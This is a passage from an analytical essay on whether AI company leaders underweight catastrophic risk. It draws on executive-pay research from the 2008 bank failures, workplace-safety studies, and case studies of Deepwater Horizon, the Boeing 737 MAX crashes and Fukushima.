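Some leaders think the risk is worth taking. Musk has argued that the probable good outcome outweighs the bad one, according to International Business Times' *AI Poses 99% Risk to Humanity, but Elon Musk Doesn't Care*. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

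Leaders therefore also have a personal stake in going faster. Suppose a leader has a 0.4% chance of dying of disease in any year, and a new model would cure all disease as soon as she released it. A six-month delay gives her a 0.2% chance of dying before the cure arrives. She should still wait if an early release adds a 1% risk of killing her, but not if it adds only 0.1%. The delay would matter less if the cures also needed long clinical trials that could start before the model was released.

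Yudkowsky and Soares object that no other engineers would accept such odds. They write that bridge designers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. AI's benefits could be much greater than a bridge's, which may justify taking more risk, but only as much as is needed to get those benefits. If six months of work would remove some of the risk, a leader who doesn't want to wait still has to show that the delay would do more harm than good.

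A few people may not share the usual fear of extinction. Musk has said that even if AI turned out badly for humanity, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". If so, he would have less personal reason to slow down than the calculation suggests.

### When beliefs don't govern action

Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI race is mostly an ordinary human failure, and that risking one's own life doesn't reliably make people careful. The Austrian rocket pioneer Max Valier died in 1930 when one of his experimental engines exploded. Thomas Midgley, the chemist who put lead in gasoline, gave himself lead poisoning while insisting it was safe. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker, disputed the evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer and later died of colon cancer, which they say is 39% more common among long-term smokers.

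These examples show that self-interest can fail, but not how often. Yudkowsky and Soares chose people who came to harm, and many others were presumably careful and survived. Fisher is a doubtful case, since their own figure implies only about a 28% chance that smoking caused his cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares also acknowledge that Midgley and Fisher persuaded themselves the danger wasn't real, while several AI leaders openly say the danger from AI is real.

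Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that some AI company leaders accept the arguments that AI is dangerous without feeling the danger. In 2015, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. They doubt that anyone who pictured the death of every friend and relative could say this so lightly. A joke is weak evidence of what someone believes, but they are right that a person can state a probability without acting on it. Leaders may also have become used to the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them with anesthesiologists, who accepted a steady death rate for more than two decades before simple monitoring standards cut it by a factor of about 100.

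Wilkins asks why Christiano sits on OpenAI's board if he believes his own warnings. The question seems unfair to Christiano, who joined the board and its safety committee in September 2026 after years of work on AI safety. Someone who expects a disaster may have a better chance of preventing it from a committee that can delay releases than from outside the company. The question is harder to answer for leaders who decide how fast to build.

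Coxon thinks the answer differs between companies. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand it well but are "locked in a race to get there first". He is one former employee, but he worked at both companies. If he is right, a frightening accident might make OpenAI's leaders more careful, while Anthropic's leaders are already frightened and would slow down only if their rivals did too.

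## Whether pay changes how much catastrophic risk companies take

Having a lot to lose does not always make leaders careful. Early in 2007, the chief executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers each held shares in their own bank worth more than $900 million. Both banks collapsed in 2008, and they lost nearly all of that money.

Some commentators argued that pay couldn't have caused the financial crisis, because nobody would knowingly risk $900 million for a bonus. They concluded that these executives must have misjudged the danger. Researchers have since tested this argument on banks and looked in other industries for signs that pay and financial pressure affect safety.

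### What the leaders of two failed banks took home

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, added up what each bank's top five executives had received since 2000, using the banks' filings with the US securities regulator. The table gives the totals in 2009 dollars, excluding salaries.

| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
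| Sales of shares and options, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |
| Value left after the collapse | $29 million | $0 |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | $798 million | $601 million |
| Net gain | $664 million | $413 million |

Shareholders who kept their shares for the whole period lost most or all of their money, but both executive teams made large net gains. Neither bank took back any of the bonuses it had paid for record profits, even though later losses wiped out those profits.

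Both banks made executives wait five years before selling most of the shares they received. The wait did little to lengthen the horizons of long-serving executives, because another batch of their older shares became free to sell each year. Both groups of executives sold shares every year, and between 2000 and 2007 they sold more than they still held in 2008.

The chief executives did less well than these totals suggest. By the same figures, Richard Fuld of Lehman gained about $222 million over the nine years, while James Cayne of Bear Stearns gained only about $28 million. If Bear Stearns had been more cautious and its share price had kept up with inflation, Cayne's original shares would have been worth about $360 million, and he would also have had his bonuses and new shares. He might well have ended up richer by taking less risk.

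But when Cayne made his decisions, a collapse was only one possibility. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that the banks' pay gave executives a reason to accept too high a chance of a large loss at some uncertain date, though they don't claim that the executives acted on it. An executive who sees no danger will take the same risks however his bank pays him.

### Whether bigger stakes made banks safer

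We can't tell from two banks whether pay made a difference, because every bank might have taken similar risks anyway. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) compared 95 American banks. They measured how much each chief executive stood to gain, at the end of 2006, from a 1% rise in the bank's share price, and then looked at how the bank performed from July 2007 to December 2008.

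Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. When the stake was one standard deviation (a common measure of variation) larger, the bank's share return was 9.6 percentage points lower and its return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' money) was 10.5 points lower. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no clear link between performance and large cash bonuses or stock options after allowing for other differences between the banks, such as size.

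The chiefs also lost an average of $31.5 million on their shares, with a median loss of $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no share sales in 2007 or 2008, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any of the chiefs had used financial contracts to protect themselves against a fall in the share price. They suggest that the chiefs took risks they believed were good for shareholders but that turned out badly.

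The two studies can both be right, although Bhagat and Bolton (2011) treat them as rival explanations. An executive can take out a fortune over eight years and still lose another in the ninth, as Cayne and Fuld did. They had the two largest stakes among the chief executives of all 95 banks. Both studies also conclude that executives didn't see the collapse coming.

Bebchuk and colleagues can't show whether executives would have behaved differently under other contracts. Fahlenbrach and Stulz compare banks with one another, so they could miss an effect common to all of them. If nearly every bank paid its executives in a way that encouraged risk, differences in pay between banks might explain little, even if pay had made the whole industry more dangerous.

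The link between large stakes and bad results may also exist partly because risk-taking made the stakes large. If a bank took big risks during the boom, its share price probably rose, which made its chief's stake more valuable by the end of 2006. Fahlenbrach and Stulz controlled for the bank's size and its share return in 2006, but this might not capture several years of growth. When they measured the stake as a percentage of the company instead of in dollars, the link with share returns was no longer statistically significant.

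So the study is weak evidence that large stakes make leaders reckless. It is stronger evidence that large stakes don't make them careful, because if they did, these banks should have done better.

### Pay that disappears in a bankruptcy

Shares may be the wrong kind of stake to give executives if the aim is to limit catastrophic risk. A bank borrows most of its money, so its shareholders receive all the gains from a successful gamble but lose only what they invested if it fails.

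Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, funded by $95 billion of borrowing and $5 billion from shareholders. It can take a gamble with an even chance of gaining $6 billion or losing $10 billion. On average, the gamble loses $2 billion. But shareholders can't lose more than their $5 billion, so on average they gain $0.5 billion. If the gamble fails, the bank's lenders or the government's deposit insurance fund bear the other $5 billion of the loss. A chief executive who owns 1% of the shares gains $5 million on average, and she takes the gamble because her interests match her shareholders'.

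Now suppose the bank also owes her a $20 million pension, which she would lose if it failed. The gamble then costs her $5 million on average, so she refuses it. Economists use the term "inside debt" for pensions and deferred pay that a company owes its own executives. If the company goes bankrupt, the executives must claim the money alongside its other creditors.

In 2007, Rangarajan Sundaram and David Yermack published a study of chief executives' pensions at 237 large American companies. They found that executives with more inside debt, meaning pensions and other money their company owed them, ran their companies more conservatively. Rosalind Bennett, Levent Güntay and Haluk Unal later found that American banks whose chief executives had more inside debt relative to their shares in 2006 were less likely to default and did better in the financial crisis.

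These results fit the theory, but cautious people may choose employers that offer good pensions. Sundaram and Yermack also found that inside debt becomes a larger part of executives' incentives as they age, and older executives might be more careful anyway.

Inside debt would also have to be very large to make leaders account for harm to outsiders. In the example of the $1,000 billion AI company, releasing the model early raises the value of a leader's shares by 3%. At a 1% risk of an accident that destroys the company, she would wait only if she also stood to lose deferred pay worth more than twice her shares. For her to break even at the same level of risk as society, the deferred pay would have to be worth ten times her shares. A manager with $10 million in shares would need $100 million in deferred pay, and a founder with $10 billion would need $100 billion.

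Lenders want their money back, which doesn't necessarily lead them to care about safety. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain more power over how it operates. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workers' injuries and illnesses increased after such breaches and attributed the increase to pressure to cut costs. A leader with a large pension at stake has a good reason to avoid bankruptcy, but she may try to do so by spending less on protecting other people.

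### When an executive's shares vest

It is hard to learn much from comparing executives with different pay, because companies don't assign pay at random. Bold people may look for jobs that offer a lot of stock, and boards that want executives to take risks may offer more of it. Studying the dates when shares vest avoids much of this problem. Boards usually set those dates years in advance, so how much vests in a particular quarter has little to do with how the business is doing then.

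*Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) used this to test whether executives become more short-sighted when they are about to sell stock. The sample had 26,724 quarterly observations of chief executives at American companies between 2006 and 2010. When the amount of stock vesting in a quarter was one standard deviation higher, the chief executive sold about $140,000 more stock that quarter, 16% above the average.

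Investment also grew more slowly. The difference was 0.2% of the company's assets per year, or 11% of the average company's investment. For a typical company in the sample, with assets of $856 million, that was about $1.8 million a year. Companies were more likely to issue good news about their expected earnings in these quarters, and chief executives tended to sell shares soon afterward.

The result held when Edmans and colleagues counted only shares granted at least two years earlier. Few boards could predict a weak quarter that far ahead, so it is unlikely that the result arose because boards scheduled vesting for times when they expected fewer good projects.

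The executives might also have been cutting waste. If so, we would expect them to improve the business in other ways, but operating costs and sales growth didn't change. Edmans and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe whether the lost projects were worthwhile. Share prices are another clue. Edmans, Fang and Huang (2019), in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives*, found that companies were more likely to buy back shares or announce an acquisition when more of the chief executive's stock was vesting. These companies' shares did better around the time of the decisions and worse later.

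This is the best evidence here that an executive's time horizon changes what a company does. But the effect is fairly small, perhaps because most executives still have a lot to lose. The average chief executive in the sample had about $785,000 of stock vesting in a quarter and another $5.7 million that would vest later. The study also measured spending on research, buildings and equipment, not safety. It shows that leaders will trim investment when they are about to sell stock, but it doesn't show that they will accept a higher chance of destroying the company.

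### Injuries and profit targets

Workplace injuries are more direct evidence about safety. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injury rates at companies that met or just beat analysts' profit forecasts with those at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. A company that only just meets a forecast is more likely to have strained to do it.

Caskey and Ozel estimated that workplace injury rates were 5% to 15% higher in periods when a company just met its earnings forecast, after allowing for other differences. Their sample covered 35,350 yearly records from workplaces owned by 868 companies, according to MEC&F Expert Engineers' *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure* (2017). OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports that about 1 worker in 24 was injured at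 companies that met or just beat forecasts, compared with about 1 in 27 at the others.

Spending cuts and heavier workloads probably both contributed to the injuries. Injuries were more common where these companies had cut optional spending, which includes safety training and supervision, and where employees were producing more, probably by working faster or longer.

The link was weaker in industries with strong unions, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. Caskey and Ozel explain in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017) that these conditions make the cost of injuries harder to overlook. They think managers overlook a small chance of injury when they are close to a profit target.

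That explanation supports the misjudged-probability view, but the results also fit two other explanations. Managers with short horizons would care most about this quarter's target, and managers who expected workers to bear the cost of injuries would become more careful when the company had to pay more of it. The study can't separate these explanations, and it doesn't show that executives' pay caused the pressure. Fear for their jobs could have had the same effect, as it seemed to among the finance chiefs in the 2003 survey.

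Attention from stock analysts can also make companies safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed, particularly where the company's own oversight was weak. Managers also discussed safety more often on investor calls when more analysts took part. So managers may be tempted to cut corners to meet a forecast, but the analysts who write forecasts may notice if they do. Analysts can look up injury records, but there is no similar record of how much catastrophic risk an AI company is taking.

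### Shortages of money and shortages of time

Companies also seem to neglect safety when they are short of money. Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw studied injuries at American workplaces from 2002 to 2009. Injury rates rose after companies took on more debt or their cash flow fell, and dropped when cash flow improved, according to the trade magazine The Safety Mag. Wardlaw explained that companies in financial difficulty tend to pay their lenders first and neglect things whose value is hard to measure or slow to appear. The value of preventing a catastrophe has both features.

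A company's value also fell substantially when its injury rate rose, so neglecting safety seems to have hurt shareholders too. But the study didn't vary companies' finances at random, so bad management could have caused both the money trouble and the injuries.

In a 1990 study of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, the economist Nancy Rose similarly found that less profitable airlines had more accidents, especially if they were small. Airline accidents can kill hundreds of people, so they are closer to catastrophes than ordinary injuries are, but the study is about profits rather than pay.

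A study of American metal mines suggests that rich companies are not necessarily safe. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) examined how safety changed with world metal prices, which a single mine can hardly influence. When prices rose, injuries and safety violations increased substantially. When a mine received more cash without a better price for its current output, injuries fell.

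Higher prices gave the mines more money for safety, but they also made each hour of lost production more expensive, and the second effect was stronger. Likewise, in the AI example, six months of safety work is so costly because the company gives up the $30 billion gain from an early release. If stronger demand for the model doubled that gain, the company's break-even risk would rise from 3% to 6%, however much cash it had. Frontier developers have raised huge sums while demand for their products has been growing very fast, so they may be more like mines in a boom than struggling airlines.

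### From frequent injuries to rare catastrophes

Most of this evidence concerns events that happen often enough for researchers to compare their rates. Caskey and Ozel could detect a difference of around 12% in injury rates because about 4% of workers were injured each year. Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to detect a difference of that size in their risk.

If 868 companies each had a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe every year, we would expect about nine catastrophes over ten years. If financial pressure raised each company's risk by 12%, we would expect about ten, and nobody could tell that increase from chance.

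Even a doubling of the risk could be hard to detect. If half of the companies had a 0.1% yearly risk and the other half 0.2%, we would expect about four catastrophes in the first group and nine in the second. But if both groups were equally safe, 13 catastrophes would still split at least that unevenly about 27% of the time. With only a handful of frontier developers, we won't be able to tell from statistics on AI catastrophes whether pay affects them, at least not in time to prevent one.

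We don't know whether leaders who cut corners on injury prevention would also do so on catastrophe prevention. They might be more likely to cut corners on catastrophes, because they get less warning. If a factory cuts training, injuries may rise within months, which gives its managers a chance to correct the mistake, but leaders who cut catastrophe prevention will usually see no effect.

On the other hand, an executive can keep her job if the injury rate rises slightly, but she could lose her job, her fortune or her life in a catastrophe. She might sensibly tolerate a few more injuries while taking great care to avoid a catastrophe. The bank evidence is the closest test of this argument, because bank chiefs stood to lose their jobs and much of their wealth, but it gives the argument little support. However, the bankers seem not to have seen the danger, whereas several AI leaders have publicly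 described the dangers of AI.

The studies are good evidence that short-term pressure changes ordinary decisions. Such pressure plausibly also makes leaders accept more catastrophic risk, but nobody has shown this directly. The vesting effect is modest, which suggests that pay alone is unlikely to explain very reckless behavior.

### Founders and hired managers

The evidence on vesting applies mainly to hired managers, because a founder whose shares vested long ago has no quarter in which she first becomes able to sell them. Edmans and colleagues found at most a weak link between investment and the stock that CEOs already owned outright. They warn that this result is hard to interpret, because a CEO who expects the company to do well may both keep her shares and invest more.

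A founder with enough votes to keep her job has less to fear from a missed profit target. If she never sells her stock, she bears her full share of any loss to the company, so short horizons can't explain much of her behavior. If she still takes too much risk, the more likely reasons are that she misjudges the risk, other people would bear most of the harm, or she expects a rival to take the risk anyway.

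None of these studies looks at founders separately. Cayne is perhaps the closest comparison, since he had a stake of about $1 billion and kept roughly two-thirds of his shares until the collapse. But he didn't found Bear Stearns, and he is only one case. His example does show that a leader can keep most of a very large stake and still run a company that fails. A founder's promise never to sell her shares should therefore reassure investors more about her motives than about her judgment.

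## What leaders knew before Deepwater Horizon, the 737 MAX crashes and Fukushima

Catastrophes are too rare for statistics to show how leaders treat them, but records from individual disasters can show what leaders knew. After a big enough accident, investigators can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. The 2010 explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, the 2018 and 2019 crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and the 2011 meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant all left such records. In each case we can ask who had estimated the risk, whether the estimate reached the executives and the board, what prevention would have cost, what leaders received bonuses for, and who bore the loss.

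### The last weeks at the Macondo well

On April 20, 2010, oil and gas burst out of Macondo, a deep well that BP was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico from a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. The resulting explosion killed 11 people, and the well spilled nearly 5 million barrels of oil, according to the Federal Depository Library Program's *Deep Water*.

BP's leaders knew in general that a well could blow out. Lamar McKay, who ran the company's American business, told a court in 2013 that BP had identified a blowout as a big risk. But nobody seems to have worked out how likely one was at the Deepwater Horizon's well as problems there mounted. The National Commission on the BP/Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling concluded in its official report, *Deep Water*, that BP had no adequate process for judging the risks of late changes to the well's design and procedures.

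Plans for the well changed many times late in the project, which was about six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget. The rig cost about $1 million a day. BP's engineers used 6 centralizers, which hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can seal it evenly. The contractor Halliburton's computer model had indicated that 21 were needed. Halliburton's laboratory tests suggested that its cement mixture was unstable, but it didn't give BP all the results. On the last morning, BP sent home a crew that had come to test the cement in the well. That evening, workers on the rig ran a pressure test that showed the seal was leaking, but they explained away the readings and carried on.

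The canceled cement test would have cost about $128,000, or roughly $600,000 including up to half a day of rig time. BP eventually estimated that the accident cost it about $65 billion. The test was therefore worth paying for, from its shareholders' point of view, if it reduced the chance of a blowout by 1 in 100,000. Even if BP had expected to lose only a tenth as much, a reduction of 1 in 10,000 would have been enough.

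So the view that others bear the loss explains little here. The law capped an oil company's liability for economic damage at $75 million, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken safety rules. But BP also had to pay for the cleanup, and it faced fines and the loss of its reputation.

The misjudged-probability view best fits Deepwater Horizon. The people who misread the pressure test were on the rig, and some of them died. Managers from BP and Transocean were also on board that day, partly to celebrate seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work. None of them would knowingly have stood on a rig that was about to explode. They failed to see the danger even though their own lives were at stake.

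The best evidence for short horizons is BP's performance reviews. Federal investigators found that nearly all the reviews of BP employees who had worked on the well listed ways the employee had saved money. Someone who earns credit for saving time may more readily accept a reassuring explanation of a strange reading. The two views are compatible here, because pressure to save time can cause the misjudgment.

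### Transocean's best year for safety

Nine of the 11 people killed on the Deepwater Horizon worked for Transocean. In its 2011 statement to shareholders, the company still called 2010 "the best year in safety performance" in its history, based on its rates of recorded incidents and their potential severity. It paid its senior executives safety bonuses for the year, which they gave to a fund for the victims' families after public criticism.

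The figures could have been accurate. Suppose a company has 18,000 workers and 180 of them suffer a recordable injury in a normal year. The next year, better training cuts these injuries by 10%, to 162, but an explosion kills nine people. The total is 171 cases, 5% fewer than the year before, and the company's executives have hit their target.

A simple injury rate counts a death and a broken finger alike. It also counts only harm that has already happened, so it doesn't measure the risk of a blowout. Crews can prevent falls with gloves, handrails and training, but they need good cement and a correct reading of the pressure to prevent a blowout.

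In 2007, after an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people, a panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker had already found that the company mistook low injury rates for evidence that its refineries were safe. BP's executive bonuses depended partly on safety even before Macondo, but a safety bonus helps only if the company measures the right danger. After the disaster, BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, made safety the only measure for employees' bonuses in the last quarter of 2010.

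### What Boeing's engineers knew about MCAS

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor sent false readings to flight software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the plane handled. Before the first crash, the company had not told pilots the system existed.

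The most detailed public account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it in harsh language, but it draws on about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

Boeing had a clear warning in 2012. One of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS misfired in a simulator, and he described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing's engineers noted the test result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. Yet Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, said he didn't learn of it until 2020, and the committee's staff found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA or the airlines. In 2016, a Boeing employee authorized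 to act for the FAA also raised concerns about faulty sensor data and repeated MCAS activation, but Boeing didn't make adequate changes and the FAA didn't hear about the concerns.

Boeing doesn't seem to have calculated the probability of the failure that brought down both planes. Its engineers recognized that one sensor could send bad data, but left that failure out of their formal failure analysis on the basis of "engineering judgment". They expected pilots to correct any malfunction.

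The software looked cheap to fix. A month after the first crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines' pilots that changes might take about six weeks, although the MAX was eventually grounded for 20 months. Training was the bigger expense. Part of the MAX's appeal against Airbus's new A320neo was that pilots who already flew the 737 wouldn't need time in a simulator. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed simulator training.

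The engineers seem to have treated a small risk as zero, which again supports the misjudged-probability view. Boeing's secrecy about MCAS counts against that view, since people who believe a system is harmless have less reason to hide it. But Boeing's staff also wanted to avoid closer scrutiny and more training, and in 2013 they planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system for that reason. They could have done so while sincerely believing it was safe.

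Most of the victims were passengers, but Boeing's shareholders also lost heavily. By January 2020, the company estimated that the grounding would cost more than $18 billion. A leader who knew how dangerous MCAS was should have paid for simulator training, even if she cared only about shareholders.

### The forecast of 15 more crashes

In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA staff calculated that without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its 30-year life, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA had already reminded pilots how to respond and expected a fix by July 2019, and it let the MAX keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387.

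The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls this gambling with the public's safety. But the forecast assumed a fleet of 4,800 planes. If the risk was the same for every plane in every year, the forecast implied about one crash for every 9,600 years of service by a single plane. At that rate, the chance of a crash among about 390 planes flying for the seven months until July would have been a little over 2%.

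A crash would have killed about 190 people, so the expected number of deaths was between four and five. US policymakers value a life at $10 million, so those expected deaths would be valued at about $45 million. A seven-month grounding would have cost Boeing and the airlines billions. Based on the FAA's figures, letting the planes fly would have been the better choice if only money were considered.

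But the figures depended on the assumption that 99 out of 100 pilots would respond correctly. If 10 in 100 had failed instead of one, the chance of a crash by July would have been about 21%. Boeing hadn't shared the 2012 simulator test, which was a good reason to doubt the assumption. The second crash came three months after the FAA's forecast, which had implied only about a 1% chance of a crash by then.

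A director who heard "2%" could have given it full weight and still approved a very dangerous decision. Boeing could also have taken precautions much cheaper than a grounding, such as telling pilots exactly what MCAS did and having them practice in a simulator. In January 2019, it was still proposing to add only written material to their training.

An FAA review board in Seattle discussed the forecast, but it isn't clear which senior leaders saw it. The agency wouldn't tell the committee, and its head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, said he wasn't familiar with the details.

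### Boeing's board

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors and officers over the crashes. In September 2021, a Delaware judge allowed most of the case against the directors to continue. She found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board set up no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the two crashes, according to The D&O Diary (2021). She dismissed the claims against the officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

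If the allegations are true, the directors had no regular way to hear about the risk from MCAS, and did not decide that it was worth taking. But the judge ruled only on whether the case could go ahead, and the two sides settled before trial for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

*Boeing* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) describes the ruling as one of several in which Delaware judges let shareholders pursue claims against independent directors after a product safety disaster. These cases may encourage boards to ask about safety, though the threat of liability is weaker if insurers always pay.

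Boeing's top executives earned annual bonuses mainly for cash flow, profit and revenue. Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive during both crashes, lost his job in December 2019 but left with about $62 million in stock and pension benefits. The bonuses support the short-horizon view to some extent, because simulator training would have immediately hurt the measures they were based on. But there is no sign that Muilenburg had seen the 2012 test result before the first crash and ignored it to protect his bonus.

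Boeing later tied pay more closely to safety. The biggest change came in 2024, after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Safety and quality now determine 60% of the annual bonus score in the commercial airplane business. Before the change, financial results determined 75% of annual awards.

### TEPCO's 15.7-meter wave

Tokyo Electric Power Company, or TEPCO, ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami about 15 meters high flooded the plant and cut off the power needed to cool its reactors, three of which melted down. More than 22,600 people were still living away from their homes in May 2026, according to Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026).

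TEPCO had raised its estimate of the tsunami danger several times. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it originally designed the plant for a sea level about 3.1 meters above normal, based on a 1960 tsunami from Chile, and raised its protection to between 5.4 and 5.7 meters in 2002. The same year, a government body published a long-term assessment of earthquake risks off Japan's northeastern coast. Greenpeace International's *Lessons from Fukushima* reports that in 2007 a TEPCO team estimated a 10% chance of a tsunami of at least 6 meters within 50 years.

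That is about 0.2% a year, or 1% over five years in charge. A wave just over 6 meters high wouldn't have flooded the reactor buildings, which stood about 10 meters above the sea. But in June 2008, TEPCO staff used the government's assessment to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 meters.

This estimate reached senior executives. Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, heard it that June and approved a plan to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review its guidelines for calculating tsunamis. Ichiro Takekuro, the executive in charge of nuclear plants, also received it. TEPCO took no specific measures in response, and its board never discussed the figure. The company told the regulator about its tsunami estimates on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami, in a meeting that lasted 30 or 40 minutes.

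TEPCO had a case for more study. According to Nuclear Engineering International, it later called the 15.7-meter figure a trial calculation that assumed severe conditions without a reasonable model of where the wave would start. No such tsunami was known to have started off Fukushima. TEPCO had also looked for traces of a huge ninth-century tsunami and, according to its own timeline, found none in the south of Fukushima Prefecture.

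But while they waited, the executives could have ordered watertight doors or an emergency power supply on higher ground. Either would have been quicker and cheaper than an offshore breakwater. Staff told Muto in July 2008 that a breakwater would take about four years and cost tens of billions of yen, so it wouldn't have been ready in time.

At 0.2% a year, the chance of a tsunami above 6 meters between June 2008 and March 2011 was about 0.6%. A court later put the damage from the accident at ¥13.32 trillion. If a tenth of such waves were high enough to cause that accident, society's expected loss from the delay was about ¥8 billion. TEPCO's shareholders had roughly ¥3 trillion to lose, so their expected loss was under ¥2 billion. If ¥5 billion could have bought protection for that whole period, it would have been worth spending for society but not for shareholders, at least over those years.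 The one-tenth is a guess, but the example shows we can't rule out the view that others bear the loss.

The misjudged-probability view still seems to fit slightly better. The leaders asked for a study and did nothing else, so they acted as if the risk were zero until the study was finished. Disaster myopia also predicts this, since no living person had seen a tsunami that large at the site.

An internal TEPCO document from 2008 is the strongest evidence that the company didn't make an honest mistake. According to *Fukushima power plant operator 'knew of need to protect against tsunami'*, the document called better tsunami defenses "inevitable", and managers discussed it at the plant that September. TEPCO replied in court that the tsunami estimate alone wouldn't have led it to improve the defenses. The company also had reason to fear what it might have to do if it accepted the estimate, because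 an earthquake in 2007 had shut its largest nuclear plant and pushed it to its first annual loss in 28 years.

Pay is a weak explanation for TEPCO's decisions. Japanese executives at the time earned mostly fixed salaries, so the company's leaders had little to gain from a higher share price, though they also had little to lose if the shares collapsed. The company's culture may have mattered more. The International House of Japan (2026) says inquiries into the accident criticized TEPCO's poor internal communication and its employees' habit of obeying superiors without question. An engineer in such a company might not object when a vice president asks for another study.

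### Two courts, one estimate

TEPCO's shareholders sued its former leaders, and in July 2022 a Tokyo court ordered four of them to pay the company ¥13.32 trillion (about $97 billion). The court found that they had failed to prepare properly for a tsunami (Fortune, 2022). The main dispute was whether the government's long-term earthquake assessment was credible (Johnston, *Former Tepco executives ordered to pay ¥13 trillion to company over Fukushima*, 2022).

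The Tokyo High Court overturned the order on June 6, 2025. It ruled that the executives could not have foreseen such a large tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025). Three months earlier, the Supreme Court had also cleared Muto and Takekuro of criminal responsibility, according to CNIC's *News Watch*. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026) mentions no later ruling in the shareholders' case.

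These decisions don't settle whether the executives gave the risk enough weight. The High Court considered whether they could have foreseen the tsunami, but a company deciding whether to move a generator uphill has to judge whether even a small chance of such a wave justifies the cost. The executives may have been wrong to ignore the estimate even if they had no legal duty to act on it.

The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, complained that under the court's reasoning nobody can be liable for safety negligence, because earthquakes and tsunamis still can't be predicted, according to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*. He overstates this, since a court could find a better-supported warning credible. But his complaint is fair for rare disasters, because warnings about them are usually disputed until the disaster happens.

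The 2022 order was also far too large to work as an ordinary penalty. Split equally, it came to more than ¥3 trillion for each of the four, which none of them could pay.

TEPCO has had to pay evacuees, while the courts have ruled that the government is not liable. A court ordered TEPCO to pay again in October 2026, Caixin reported. But the company survived only because the government put in public money and took control of it in 2012, so taxpayers and displaced residents bore much of the loss.

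### Risks that executives saw and risks they didn't

Executives can discount only a risk that they have heard about. The warnings in these three cases reached very different levels.

| Warning | Who is known to have received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Halliburton's tests of unstable cement | Halliburton's staff; BP's engineers saw some results | Pumped the cement |
| Boeing's 10-second simulator test | Boeing's engineers | Assumed that pilots would respond faster |
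| The FAA's forecast of 15 crashes | An FAA review board | Let the MAX fly until Boeing had a fix |
| TEPCO's 15.7-meter wave | Two senior nuclear executives | Asked for more study |

Only TEPCO's case clearly shows senior executives receiving a specific estimate and discounting it. We don't know whether the chief executives of BP and Boeing would have acted on the warnings or ignored them too.

Leaders can be at fault for not knowing about a risk, even if nobody reported it to them. Directors decide what information to ask for, so a board that receives monthly figures on profits and injuries but none on blowouts or software failures has chosen what to monitor, even if nobody noticed. Leaders may also prefer not to know, as when DuPont's executives refused to pay for a study of C8. But a board can also fail to ask because every number it sees is improving, and Transocean's injury rates would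 have reassured even a director who cared a great deal about safety.

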